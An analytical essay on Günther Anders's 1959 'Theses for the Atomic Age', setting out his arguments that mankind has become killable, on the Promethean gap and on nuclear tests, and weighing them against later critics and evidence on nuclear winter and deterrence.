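# Günther Anders's "Theses for the Atomic Age" and the idea that mankind can be killed

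## How the Theses were written and what they argue

"Theses for the Atomic Age" is a short philosophical text by Günther Anders about how nuclear weapons have changed the human condition. Anders wrote it in 1959 for students in West Berlin. It consists of 22 numbered theses, each with its own heading, and runs to eight pages in the 2014 English reprint. Anders argues that people have been able to destroy mankind at any moment since August 1945, and that they can do nothing to rid themselves of that ability. He is most troubled that hardly anyone can imagine such an event, let alone fear it as much as they should.

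Anders (1902–1992) came from a German-Jewish family in Breslau, today Wrocław in Poland, and studied philosophy under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and Martin Heidegger. His family name was Stern. A Berlin editor who already had too many writers by that name suggested that he call himself "something different". According to Harold Marcuse, in *Günther Anders on the Web*, Anders replied that they should then call him "different" (*anders* in German). He fled to Paris in 1933 and moved to the United States in 1936, where he lived on odd jobs, including work on an assembly line and in Hollywood. In 1950 he returned to Europe and settled in Vienna.

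Anders heard the news of Hiroshima on American radio and could not write about it for years. In a 1982 introduction, quoted on the website Aphelis, he recalled that he managed a first, unsteady attempt only in 1952 or 1953. The last chapter of his main book, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956; in English, *The Obsolescence of the Human*), is about the bomb. In 1958 he travelled to Hiroshima and met survivors.

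### A paper for discussion

In the late 1950s Konrad Adenauer's government planned to equip the West German army with nuclear weapons under American control. The Social Democrats led a campaign against the plan, called "Fight the Nuclear Death". Anna Pollmann's *The Second Death* (2024) puts the number of protesters at one and a half million. In 1959 the party accepted NATO's doctrine of deterrence and left the campaign, but the protest continued outside parliament. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership was trying to bring West Berlin into East Germany, and President Eisenhower declared that he would accept even nuclear war to preserve the city's status.

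Anders was by then in demand as a speaker, but he complained in 1958 to the political theorist Hannah Arendt, his former wife, that people wanted nothing but exclamation points from a "so-called nuclear moral expert". In February 1959 the Students' Committee against Nuclear Armament brought him to Berlin, where he held a two-day seminar at the Free University on the moral problems of the atomic age. At the end the students asked for a paper they could discuss, and Anders gave them the Theses. According to the editors' notes in the Spanish edition, *Tesis para la Era Atómica* (2019), he wanted them to use the text only for debate.

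That origin explains much of the tone. Pollmann calls the Theses a manifesto and finds them simpler than Anders's 1956 book. Anders had already answered the charge of overstatement in the introduction to that book. He argued that some things remain invisible unless one enlarges them, as a microscope does, so one must either exaggerate or give up on knowledge. The comparison is slightly too favorable to him, since one can check what a microscope shows against other instruments.

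The magazine *Berliner Hefte* printed the Theses in 1960. *The Massachusetts Review* published an English translation by Charlotte Zelka, Anders's third wife, in 1962 (pp. 493–505). Anders included the Theses in a 1972 collection of his writings on the bomb, *Endzeit und Zeitenende* ("Time of the End and End of Time"), which his publisher reissued in 1981 as *Die atomare Drohung* ("The Atomic Threat").

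The text now in print differs somewhat from the paper of February 1959. Its notes cite books from 1961, so they are later than even the first magazine printing. Thesis 18 also names Claude Eatherly, a Hiroshima squadron pilot to whom Anders first wrote in June 1959. Anders may have known of Eatherly earlier, but the notes alone show that he went back to the text.

### The last age

Anders dates the new age to 6 August 1945. From that day people have had the power to turn any place on the planet, and the planet itself, into a Hiroshima. This makes them omnipotent, if only in a negative way, but also powerless, since anyone can wipe them out at any moment. However long the age lasts, it is the last one, because its defining feature is the possibility of self-extinction, and only extinction could end that possibility (thesis 1).

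In Thesis 1, Anders claims that the possibility of catastrophe is permanent, but he does not predict that the catastrophe will happen. The thesis does not include his reason, which he gave in an earlier essay, *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957). He argued there that even if governments destroyed every bomb, people would still in a sense "have" the bombs, because they would know how to make them.

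Anders therefore calls the present "the time of the end", in which mankind could be destroyed at any moment, and distinguishes it from "the end of time", the destruction itself. Moral philosophers used to ask how we should live, but for Anders the question is now whether we will live at all. In thesis 2 he answers that we must make the time of the end endless. Whoever accepts this believes an apocalypse is possible and fights to prevent it, a combination Anders thinks is new. His apocalypse also lacks the consolation of the biblical one because, as Christian Dries and Sara Walker (2023) point out in *Endzeitstimmungsbild*, no kingdom follows it.

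In Theses 6 and 7, Anders extends our responsibility to people everywhere and to future generations. Radioactive clouds cross borders, so everybody is within deadly reach of everybody else, and test explosions harm people who are not yet born. If we set fire to our own house, he writes, the flames will leap across to the unbuilt houses of the future. He also counts the dead among those at risk, because with nobody left to remember them, they would die a second death and it would be as though they had never existed.

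### The bomb in politics

In thesis 3 Anders argues that atomic weapons define the situation in which politics takes place, rather than being one item in it. He calls this the atomic situation and, in thesis 4, declares it the real enemy. Because it threatens everyone, he argues, old enemies must become allies, and peace campaigners are wasting their time if they shut out the people they want to live in peace with. In thesis 5 he rejects the view, which he attributes to the philosopher Karl Jaspers and the politician Franz Josef Strauss, that only the threat of total annihilation keeps totalitarianism in check. He replies that the threat is itself totalitarian, because it turns the earth into a concentration camp without an exit.

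Bombs are also an exception to the ordinary logic of production. Enlarging an arsenal that can already kill everyone achieves nothing, because people cannot become "deader than dead" (thesis 16). Engineers who work on so-called clean bombs improve their product by weakening its effect.

Thesis 17 responds to a dispute from April 1957, when eighteen nuclear scientists published a manifesto in Göttingen against the government's plans and Adenauer told them that the matter was outside their competence. Anders took this reply as proof of moral incompetence. He argued that nobody is a specialist in whether mankind should exist, and that democracy gives citizens a say in matters beyond their own trade. His argument is sound about which ends to pursue but weaker on questions of fact. His own case against the tests in *The Obsolescence of the Human* relies on specialists who had measured radioactivity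 in thyroid glands.

Anders then argues in thesis 19 that liars no longer need false statements, because a single word such as "weapon" can mislead, or a man can do terrible things and regard them as his job. The bomb is his extreme case, because it blackmails everybody simply by existing. He says that products like this have become "pseudo-persons" with principles of their own (theses 20 and 21), and that people should own and use only things whose principles they could adopt themselves. This is nearly the same demand as the single commandment in his 1957 essay.

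Taken literally, this is hard to believe, since bombs do only what people have arranged. Anders had put the idea more soberly in 1956, when he wrote that the bomb would be blackmail even in the hands of Saint Francis. On this reading, possessing the bomb is a threat, whatever the owner intends. Pollmann still sees a gap in the 1956 version, because Anders takes the idea of things that seem to act from Karl Marx but leaves out the social relations between producers, which Marx used to explain why things appear this way.

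### The Promethean gap

The middle theses (8 to 15) concern imagination and feeling. Anders writes that it is hard enough to imagine a loved one as dead, even though the world carries on after that death. A nuclear catastrophe would remove the world itself, at least the human one, and nobody has a natural ability to picture that. Anders calls us "inverted utopians" because ordinary utopians cannot produce what they imagine, while we cannot imagine what we produce (thesis 9).

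His name for this condition is *das prometheische Gefälle*, the Promethean gap, after the Titan of Greek myth who brought fire to mankind. In thesis 10 it is the distance between the power to produce and the power to imagine, and Anders gives it the place that the conflict between spirit and flesh, or between duty and inclination, held in older ethics. The fuller definition is in *The Obsolescence of the Human*. There Anders defines the gap as the daily growing failure of human beings to keep in step with the world of their products. He treats it as a whole family of gaps:

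- between making and imagining
- between doing and feeling
- between knowledge and conscience
- between the machine and the human body

In each pair, one capacity exceeds the other. People can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture its consequences, and they can bomb hundreds of thousands of people but cannot weep for them.

Anders then argues that large enough effects are "supraliminal", meaning too large to set off any reaction (thesis 11). Because the senses are short-sighted, he says, imagination is now the better guide to reality, and people who trust only what they perceive are the true escapists (thesis 12). He demands that people enlarge their capacity for fear (thesis 13) and concedes that they will fail repeatedly, but he finds the failure useful because it warns them against starting anything whose effects exceed what they can fear (thesis 14). In thesis 15 he joins the two halves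 of the argument, saying that distances in space and time have vanished while the distance between making and imagining grows every day.

Anders was unsure whether anyone could close such a gap. In 1956 he described the human being as a creature of limited elasticity and thought people might already have set up a world they could not grasp.

### Work without action, war without hatred

In thesis 18, Anders argues that nobody involved in annihilating mankind would experience it as an action, because work and triggering have taken the place of action. In work, people carry out a task without seeing its end product or having to care about it. Those whom Hitler employed in the extermination camps thought they had done nothing, because they had only worked. Triggering means pushing a button, which doesn't even take the effort of work. The person at the button and the people who die are in different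 places, so no one can perceive what he is doing. Anders rejects the idea that people who only work have done nothing, and insists that all work is action.

Anders's listeners had a recent example in the Ulm trial of 1958, where members of a Nazi killing unit who had murdered more than 5,000 Jews received reduced sentences as accessories, after a plea that responsibility had been divided among many. Pollmann finds it surprising that Anders did not mention the trial in his Berlin lecture on responsibility.

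In thesis 22, Anders argues that hatred also disappears when killers and victims never meet. In Hiroshima he had noticed that survivors seldom spoke of those who had caused their suffering, and that they did so with little hatred. He found this macabre. He thought governments would still need hatred for morale and would manufacture it against visible scapegoats at home, "'Jews' of all kinds".

Anders ends the Theses by saying that he wrote them to keep his words from coming true, and that nothing is more terrible than being right. He offers readers who have lost heart a maxim he calls cynical: if we are in despair, what does it matter? Let us carry on as if we were not.

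### What stands in other texts

Two of the ideas most often linked with the Theses come from Anders's earlier writings, *The Obsolescence of the Human* and the Commandments. One is the step from "all men are mortal" to the idea that mankind as a whole can be killed. The other is the claim that nuclear tests have turned the whole world into a laboratory. Each idea appears in both works, but neither appears in the Spanish edition of the Theses, which its editors corrected against the 1962 English version and a 1993 German reprint. The Theses start from the assumption that mankind can be killed.

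The Theses are easy to confuse with the Commandments, which the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published in July 1957. The titles are similar, the texts share whole trains of thought, and Charlotte Zelka translated both into English. Unlike the Theses, the Commandments are written as morning exercises, beginning "Your first thought upon awakening be: 'Atom'". Anders himself may have confused the two. In *Ten Theses on Chernobyl* (1986), he recalled ending the 1957 series with the sentence "Hiroshima is everywhere". Zelka's translation of that series ends differently, and the closest match is the heading of thesis 1, "Hiroshima as world condition".

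### Readers

The first readers of the Theses were on the West German left. Wolfgang Fritz Haug, then a student, later described the seminar and the 1956 book as the founding moments of *Das Argument*, a journal of unorthodox Marxists that he edited. Pollmann thinks Anders was probably the journal's most published author in its early years.

The 1972 collection did poorly at first. The movement had faded, Vietnam had replaced the bomb as a cause, and the first printing was only 3,300 copies. The book found more readers after NATO decided in 1979 to station new missiles in Europe. The critic Werner Fuld reported that visitors to the 1981 Protestant church congress in Hamburg had rediscovered Anders's theses, and that thousands read them there. Dries and Walker give sales of about 13,000 copies by the end of the 1980s and over 17,000 to date. They leave the question of how much influence the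 book had to future research.

According to Thesis Eleven's *Utopia Inverted* (2019), scholars had written more than 50 books on Anders, and most of the research was in German, French and Italian. The Theses appeared in English early, but readers waited much longer for a full translation of the book they build on, *The Obsolescence of the Human*. The magazine *Dissent* printed two of its chapters in 1956, and Christopher John Müller's translation of the whole book was still under way in 2024, according to Pollmann.

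## From mortal individuals to a mankind that can be killed

In the Theses Anders assumes that mankind can be killed. He had argued for it three years earlier, in the bomb chapter of *The Obsolescence of the Human*, by way of three short sentences. Anders offered them as titles for three ages of history:

1. All men are mortal.
2. All men are killable.
3. Mankind as a whole is killable.

All men are mortal by nature, whatever other people do to them. Anders thought that dictatorship and war had made the sentence "All men are mortal" out of date. Violent death had become so ordinary that a person who died naturally seemed enviable, as though he had secret connections with some foreign cosmic power. The model of human finitude had changed from Adam to Abel, whom his brother murdered. Anders describes the killing in the extermination camps as so reliable that it left no one alive. If "All men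 are mortal" had hung over the entrance in place of the sign for the showers, he writes, the condemned and their guards would have laughed at it in unison, because the true sentence there was "All men are killable."

With the bomb, the subject of the sentence changes from "all men" to "mankind." "All men" refers to people individually, and being able to kill any one of them doesn't imply being able to kill them all, just as the fact that any runner could win a race doesn't mean they could all win it. Until then, mankind had survived the deaths of its members. Anders writes that earlier powers had wiped out "only" people, cities, empires or cultures, and that there had always been a Noah or a Lot who escaped.

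The step that relies on the camps is the weakest, because people have always been able to kill one another. Anders concedes this in the Commandments, where he writes that we are not only mortal and not only "killable", since "that 'custom' has always existed", but killable "as mankind". This version of the argument is tidier because it leaves out the camps.

Still, he had reasons for including them. In a 1979 interview, summarized in an essay in Historical Materialism, he named four turning points in his intellectual life, and the last two were the genocide of the Jews and the atomic bombings. He also thought the two were crimes of the same kind. *From Genus Mortalium to Mortal Genus* (Ursitti, 2022) reports that Anders believed a war requires the possibility of resistance, and that he saw both the camps and Hiroshima as plain annihilation. But the Nazis chose their victims rather than setting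 out to kill "all men", and the sentence omits that choice. Pollmann finds many such ambivalences in Anders's analogies between the Holocaust and the bomb.

### Everyone's death and the end of the species

The end of mankind is different from the death of everyone now living. Everyone alive today will be dead in about 120 years even without a catastrophe, but mankind will continue if enough of them have had children. Conversely, universal infertility would end the species without killing anybody. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later.

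Anders had a similar thought in 1957. In the Commandments, he explains that by "mankind" he means people "spread over the provinces of time" as well as over the globe. He writes that our ancestors could think of time as an episode between two eternities, but for us it may be an episode between two nothingnesses, one made up of what nobody remembers and the other of what will never be.

In *Nuclear existentialism*, Bousquet groups Anders with Karl Jaspers and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau as thinkers preoccupied with "being-towards-species-death". The phrase adapts "being-towards-death", Heidegger's term for how each person lives in view of his own end. The change matters because a person who faces only his own death can still hope to leave something behind.

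### The last age, by premises

The argument of theses 1 and 2 is compressed, and some of it stands only in the Commandments. Spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Since August 1945, people have had the power to extinguish mankind.
2. They cannot lose this power, because they cannot unlearn how to build the bomb.
3. An age lasts as long as the feature that sets it apart from other ages.
4. So the present age can end only when mankind does.
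5. Mankind ought to go on, so people must make this age last for ever.

Anders calls our way of existing in the atomic age "not quite yet being non-existing" (1962 English text, quoted in Quarta 2022, *Living at the Time of the End*), and he calls the age itself a "respite". In another text Quarta cites, Anders declines to call the effect of nuclear energy "epochal" because the word would imply that other epochs would follow.

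The date is wrong if taken literally. By 9 August 1945 the United States had exploded the three atomic bombs it had ready, one of them in a test in New Mexico. They were enough to destroy two cities but nowhere near enough to destroy mankind. According to Ursitti, Anders answered this in his later work by arguing that the atomic age began because people possessed the formula for many more bombs, not because they had made three.

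Much therefore depends on whether the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons can disappear. Anders thought it could not. He writes in the Commandments that blueprints are as indestructible as Plato's ideas, so even a world without bombs would enjoy "hardly more than a respite". The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged this view of knowledge in 1995, after interviewing weapons designers. They argued that designers learn much of what they know by working with experienced colleagues, and that no document contains this tacit knowledge. In their view, if designing stopped and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented, and anyone who wanted them would have to invent them again.

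Building a bomb again would presumably be easier than in 1945, since everyone would know that it can be done. So Anders is right that the danger could return, but he concludes too quickly that it never goes away. He also undervalues the respite. By his own account a respite is the best that mankind can hope for, and mankind is a good deal safer when a government would need years to build a bomb than when it can launch a missile in minutes.

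More generally, if a single invention could open a new age, it isn't obvious why a later event couldn't close it.

### Could nuclear war kill everyone?

Anders regarded this as settled, writing in 1956 that all experts agreed the existing bombs were already enough to wipe out the world. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 4,000 warheads then, and nobody had yet described nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the stratosphere and dims the sun for years. Scientists published the first studies of that effect in 1982 and 1983. By then the arsenals were far larger, and Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, put the total at some fifty thousand warheads. Quarta puts it at over 13,000 for 2022.

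The best-known estimate of the famine that might follow comes from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues, who combined models of climate, crops and fisheries. In their worst case, a war between the United States and Russia puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and more than five billion people die. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion. Most of these people would starve in countries that no bomb had hit. In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State modeled only maize and found that the world harvest would shrink by about 80 percent in the worst case and by 7 percent after a small regional war.

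These numbers are terrible, but even the worst case is not extinction. More than a billion people survive, and food supplies hold up best in places such as Australia and New Zealand. The estimate may also be too high, since Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires after a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others replied that the area Reisner's team had modeled contained too little fuel to represent a dense city. When the US National Academies reviewed the field in 2025, they found large uncertainties at every step, from how much of a city would burn to how societies would cope.

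Few forecasters expect extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would reduce mankind to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The median estimate was about 0.07 percent among forecasters with strong records and about 0.55 percent among specialists. The exact figures deserve little weight because nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions.

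Today's arsenals could possibly kill everyone, though on present evidence this is unlikely. Anders allowed for survivors, but wrote in 1956 that they would be a wretched remnant, "contaminated nature in contaminated nature", and no longer historical beings. Schell likewise allows that the loss of civilization might rightly count as the end of the world. But he insists on distinguishing it from the destruction of the warring nations, of the species and of all life, because statesmen had been mentioning these outcomes more or less interchangeably and each may call for a different political response.

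The distinction is awkward for Anders because survivors can have children and remember the dead. If anyone survives, the atomic age might end without mankind ending, and much of what he says about the past and the future no longer follows.

### Must a permanent danger end in disaster?

It is tempting to reason that whatever can happen at any moment will happen sooner or later. Anders does not say so, and in thesis 1 he even allows that the age might "last forever". He is right to allow it, as a small calculation shows. (The numbers are purely illustrative and are not his.)

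If the risk of extinction is 1 percent every year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. After 500 years it is below 1 percent, and it keeps falling toward zero. If the risk instead starts at 1 percent a year but halves every decade, the chance of surviving the first decade is about 90 percent, the second about 95 percent, the third about 97.5 percent, and so on. The product of all these chances is about 82 percent, so mankind would probably survive for ever even though the risk never reaches zero.

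The likelihood of disaster in the long run depends on whether the yearly risks add up to a finite total. In the halving case, the total never exceeds 20 percentage points. With a constant risk, the total grows without limit, and the likelihood of disaster approaches certainty.

In the Commandments, Anders says that no single act abolishes the danger, "only... daily repeated acts", and that people need a firm resolution never to use the bomb. But if that resolution has the same small chance of failing every day, it will eventually fail. To make the time of the end endless, people would have to keep lowering the risk as well as refusing to use the weapons. Disarmament, which Anders treats as a mere postponement, is one way to lower it.

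### The second death

In Thesis 7, Anders describes a community across time that he calls the "International of Generations", a name that recalls the workers' Internationals. Charlotte Zelka translated the name into English as "The United Generations". Anders writes that our grandchildren are our "neighbors in time" and belong to this community as automatically as we do. Ancestors are full members too. Edmund Burke had described society in 1790 as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, but he used the idea to defend inherited institutions, while Anders is concerned with whether anyone will be left to inherit them.

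The dead are at risk because of what Anders calls the second death, an idea he had developed more fully in 1956. People used to leave behind a human world that would outlast them, so they could hope for fame. Anders thought little of fame even then, since it meant becoming immortal among mortals. He compares the famous to ship's passengers in the *Thousand and One Nights* who are held in the highest regard on deck, although nobody on land has heard of the ship. Now the ship itself may sink. Anders writes that after the end of mankind, even King Solomon's teaching that everything will have been would be too comforting, and the truth would be "Nothing was".

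Schell titled the middle chapter of his book "The Second Death". His reasoning is close to Anders's, though he dwells more on the unborn. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all future births, which Schell regards as a separate and in some ways larger loss than the deaths.

Anders's 1956 argument that the dead would lose something by mankind's extinction is a rhetorical question: if nobody remembers what has been, how would it differ from what never was? The obvious answer is that it happened. Dinosaurs lived for millions of years with nobody to remember them, and it would still be true that they had lived if no one had ever dug up a bone. Anders's wording also varies. In the Commandments and in thesis 7, it would be *as though* the dead had never existed, which describes how things would seem, although nobody would be there for them to seem that way to. His *Ten Theses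 on Chernobyl* drops the qualification and makes the false claim that our ancestors "will finally never have existed".

A further problem is that nearly everyone who has ever lived has already been completely forgotten. If being forgotten is a second death, most of the dead have died it without any bomb. An Epicurean would add that the dead feel nothing and so cannot suffer from either death.

A better case for Anders relies on the interests of the dead rather than on memory. Some philosophers, among them George Pitcher in 1984, hold that events after a person's death can harm that person by defeating what he cared about. Someone who spends her life on a cure for a disease has a stake in what happens after she dies. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people value depends on others living after them, and that many projects would seem pointless if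 everyone knew that mankind would end soon. Extinction would defeat such hopes all at once, including those of people whose names nobody knows. This is less dramatic than a second death, but it gives the living a reason to count the dead among those whom extinction would harm.

### Who is "mankind"?

In thesis 1, Anders writes of "our self-extinction", as if mankind were a single person considering suicide. But nobody expects mankind to decide to kill itself. Some governments threaten others with nuclear weapons, and most people have no say in it. Anders was more accurate in *Reflections on the H Bomb* (Dissent, 1956), the English version of his chapter, where he wrote that we can inflict absolute destruction "on each other".

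Anders had anticipated this objection. In the same chapter of 1956 he rejected the phrase "suicide of mankind" as a splendid alibi, because it makes everybody a potential accomplice and nobody actually guilty. Most people, he wrote, had neither wanted nor planned nor made the bomb. But he argued that now that they know what it means, they become guilty if they fail to open the eyes of others, so their guilt lies in the present and the future. The editors of the Spanish edition quote this passage in a note to thesis 1, evidently to prevent the misreading that his "we" invites. By 1986 his wording largely avoided this misreading. In the theses on Chernobyl he speaks of "men without imagination" who hold all the power, names President Truman, and demands that others curtail their power.

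In *The Ends of the World* (2014 in Portuguese), the Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro draw on Anders and share his sense of urgency. But they argue that for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, the end of the world already happened five centuries ago, when conquest and disease killed most of them and destroyed their societies. Their descendants know something about living after an end. Anyone who focuses on one final catastrophe for everybody can easily overlook this, and Anders did list cultures among the things that earlier powers had "only" wiped out. He could reply that the survivors of a destroyed world can still mourn it, while extinction would leave no survivors. That distinction is fair, but it hardly justifies using "only" for the destruction of a culture.

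The French philosopher Michaël Fœssel is less sympathetic. In *Après la fin du monde* (2012), subtitled a critique of apocalyptic reason, he objects that people who make averting the end their highest aim come to care only about survival and stop asking what kind of world they want. For Fœssel, a world is something that people share and can change, and they can lose it while they are all still alive.

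The criticism fits thesis 2 rather well, since Anders there replaces the question of how we should live with the question of whether we will live. But it fits thesis 5 badly, because there he attacks nuclear deterrence for turning the earth into a concentration camp. If he had cared only about survival, he would have asked only whether deterrence works.

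## The world as laboratory and the bomb that is not a weapon

In the bomb chapter of *The Obsolescence of the Human*, Anders begins one passage with "Suppose the bomb were used", but a few pages later he takes these words back as too optimistic. He argues that the bomb is in use all the time, even in peace, because governments test it and use it to pressure others.

Anders's idea that the whole world has become a laboratory comes from his discussion of the tests in section 9 of the chapter, under the heading "The experiments succeed, the experimenting fails".

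### Tests that no laboratory can hold

In the Commandments, Anders allows the word "experiment" only for something that stays within the walls of a laboratory, so that whatever goes wrong inside leaves the world outside unchanged. He thought nuclear testers were making a desperate attempt to save this principle of isolation when they went to remote coral islands. He wrote in 1956 that the effects of a test are so enormous that the laboratory becomes as large as the globe. A rehearsal then no longer differs from the real thing, and every test is an event in history that nobody can undo. He compares a test to a trial marriage, which nobody can strike from the couple's lives afterwards, and to a country that tries fascism just once. He says it would be absurd to stop trying things, but he wants people to be clear that what they cannot seal off is really happening.

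Anders's main example was a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, known as Castle Bravo. The American designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, roughly a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would hardly react, but it produced extra tritium, which fed the fusion.

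Radioactive coral dust drifted east onto inhabited atolls. The Americans had moved the people of Rongelap away before the much smaller tests of 1946, but did not do so this time, and children played in the white dust. The navy evacuated more than 200 islanders over the next few days. Most of the Rongelap children under ten at the time later developed thyroid growths. A Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, was about 130 kilometres from the explosion and outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All 23 men on board got radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September (Anders gives the month as August). Anders writes that surely nobody will claim Kuboyama died experimentally.

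Other people objected to the word at the time, but Anders adds a reason why it is wrong. The American radical Murray Bookchin put quotation marks around "mere" in *Stop the Bomb*, which warns that "mere" experiments could ruin the world's air, soil and food before any war began. Harold Shapiro, who feared McCarthyism, used a pseudonym to criticize the hydrogen bomb tests in *Experiment in Annihilation* (Laurents, 1954), an article that Jean-Paul Sartre translated into French.

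Anders was right that fallout reached everyone. By the mid-1960s atmospheric tests had nearly doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the air of the northern hemisphere, and people all over the world took it in with their food. But the average dose was small. The United Nations committee on radiation estimates that at its peak, in 1963, fallout added about 5 percent to what an average person receives from natural sources, far less than the people of Rongelap received in two days. Some early warnings also overstated the power of the bombs. Time's *The Unmentionable Subject* reported that the French physicist Charles-Noël Martin estimated that each recent hydrogen bomb equaled 1,000 to 2,500 Hiroshima bombs. Bravo, the largest American test ever, was at the bottom of that range.

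Anders's argument also depends on how governments test. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They kept testing underground, where rock holds back nearly all the radioactive material unless something goes wrong, as when the Baneberry test in Nevada broke through the surface in 1970. After 1992 the United States stopped explosive testing and relied on computer simulations and on experiments too small to start a sustained chain reaction. By Anders's definition, testing by simulation is once again an experiment. His claim that the world is the laboratory therefore fits large explosions in the open air, but not nuclear testing in general.

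Anders also argues, more loosely, that the tests are not experiments because they have lasting consequences. This argument would cover North Korea's first test in 2006, which took place underground and was still a political event. But it would also cover a vaccine trial, and by that standard hardly anything important would count as an experiment.

### A means without an end

Anders objects to the term "atomic weapon" (thesis 19). A weapon is a means, he argues, and a means disappears into its end, as a road stops at its destination. The end has to outlast the means. Since no end would survive the use of atomic bombs, they are not means and therefore not weapons.

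The 1956 version is more careful in one respect, because it allows for somebody who wants to destroy the world, like Herostratus, who burned down the temple at Ephesus to become famous. The bomb would be a means for such a person, but for anyone else its effect would be larger than any political or military purpose. Anders describes the bomb by what it is not, a method he borrows from negative theology's account of God, and calls it a monster in the old sense of a being that fits no class.

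Anders also explains why people still call the bomb a means. In an industrial society, he thinks, everything has to be useful for something else. If a chemical process leaves a by-product, the manufacturer finds or invents a purpose for it. Anders reverses the familiar saying and writes that the means now justify the ends.

The weak point of the argument is the phrase "the bomb", which covers everything from one small warhead to a world war. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in 1945, and its aim, Japan's surrender, could still be achieved afterwards. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender, but they did not destroy every possible end. Anders himself relies on this case, because he reminds readers in thesis 5 that the bomb has already been used.

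Supporters of limited nuclear war relied on the same point. In 1956 Hans Morgenthau wanted the United States to prepare to fight one with enough force to avoid defeat but not enough to provoke all-out retaliation. According to Bousquet, he gave up the idea in the following decade and came to regard the bomb as an instrument of suicide and genocide. The technology has since moved toward smaller effects. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan describes an accurate American bomb whose yield can be set to a small fraction of Hiroshima's. He wants strategists to debate whether such weapons make deterrence more credible.

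Anders would object that all this treats nuclear weapons as ordinary political tools, when every political move in the atomic situation is made under the threat of total war. The warning is fair, since no one knows whether two nuclear powers could stop after the first few explosions. But that risk doesn't show that every limited use would destroy its own purpose.

His claim that larger arsenals are pointless (thesis 16) has a similar difficulty. In 1956 he illustrated it with a short satire in the manner of Jonathan Swift. An official whose job is to make the hydrogen bomb stronger every day goes mad when he realizes that its effect no longer grows. He complains to his doctor that it is always just the same end of the world.

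The satire works only if the purpose of an arsenal is to kill everyone. Governments mostly wanted enough weapons that some would survive an attack and could be used to strike back. If a surprise attack can destroy 95 percent of a country's missiles, a country with 100 keeps 5, while a country with 1,000 keeps 50 and gives the attacker more reason to hesitate. In *Rethinking U.S. Nuclear Strategy*, Weiner interviews the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who defends nuclear superiority by arguing that a country that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take more risks in a crisis. But the rival can reason the same way and build more missiles too. Both countries end up with larger arsenals and little or no extra safety, which is close to what Anders found absurd.

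### Jaspers and the totalitarian threat

Karl Jaspers published his book on the bomb in 1958, a year before the Berlin seminar. Bousquet explains that Jaspers saw two equal dangers, the destruction of mankind and totalitarian rule. Jaspers took his idea of totalitarianism from Hannah Arendt and thought that such rule, Nazi or Soviet, destroyed the freedom that makes a life human. He therefore refused to accept totalitarian rule as a way to be safe from the bomb. In his view, people may risk their lives, and even all life, to keep that freedom.

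In thesis 5 Anders does not distinguish this view from Strauss's defence of the nuclear threat. That is unfair to Jaspers, who did not expect deterrence to work for ever. He thought that nuclear war would eventually come unless people abolished war itself, and that they could do so only if each of them first changed morally. Philosophie.ch sums up Jaspers's book as a choice between conversion and downfall.

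Anders gives four answers. The first is that the Americans dropped the bomb on Japan when they were not in danger from a totalitarian power. This shows that governments also use the bomb for other purposes, but not whether the threat restrains anyone. The second is that the argument dates from the American monopoly and has become suicidal now that both sides have the bomb. Defenders of deterrence reply that this mutual danger makes each side careful. In 1966 the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling described nuclear crises as a competition in taking risks, in which a country can gain something without wanting to carry out its threat.

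A better answer is that political systems can change, whereas a nuclear war would rule out any further change. Thirty years after Anders wrote this, the Soviet Union collapsed without a war, and the people who had lived under its rule could start again. Supporters of deterrence can cite the same history, since they believe that nuclear weapons gave the West time to wait. But a nuclear war would still be irreversible in a way that political rule is not, and Jaspers does not account for this difference when he gives the two equal weight.

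In his last answer, that the threat is itself totalitarian, Anders confuses being in danger with being ruled. The students in West Berlin lived under the nuclear threat, but they could invite Anders to denounce it. A student in East Berlin who organized a seminar against Soviet bombs would have risked prison. His argument is stronger for people in countries without nuclear weapons, who face the danger but have no vote on the governments that cause it.

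Anders did not side with the Soviets. Jungle World notes that he rejected both anti-Soviet thinking and the belief of many on the left that nuclear technology served humane purposes in the right hands. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) raises the more practical objection that disarmament campaigns are much more likely to influence democracies than dictatorships. In Thesis 4, Anders asks campaigners to include their opponents, but this was hard where the opponents' governments did not allow independent protest.

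It is hard to tell from history whether deterrence works. *If You Want Peace, Prepare for War* recalls that a writer named Faure once thought 400 aircraft able to annihilate twenty German cities would be the best guarantee of peace. The air raids of the Second World War proved him wrong. Nuclear weapons made his calculation look more realistic, and the great powers have fought no full-scale war against each other since 1945. But this is a single case, and it can't be rerun without the bomb to test whether deterrence kept the peace.

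### Blackmail by existing

Anders regards the bomb's mere existence as blackmail, so he thinks the question of how to use it comes too late (thesis 19). He wrote in 1956 that Hitler still had to give the government in Prague an ultimatum, but the owner of the bomb need not say a word. The owner also cannot threaten only his enemy, because the bomb's effects would spread so far that he threatens everyone, including his own people, like a person in a family quarrel who shouts that he will kill them all.

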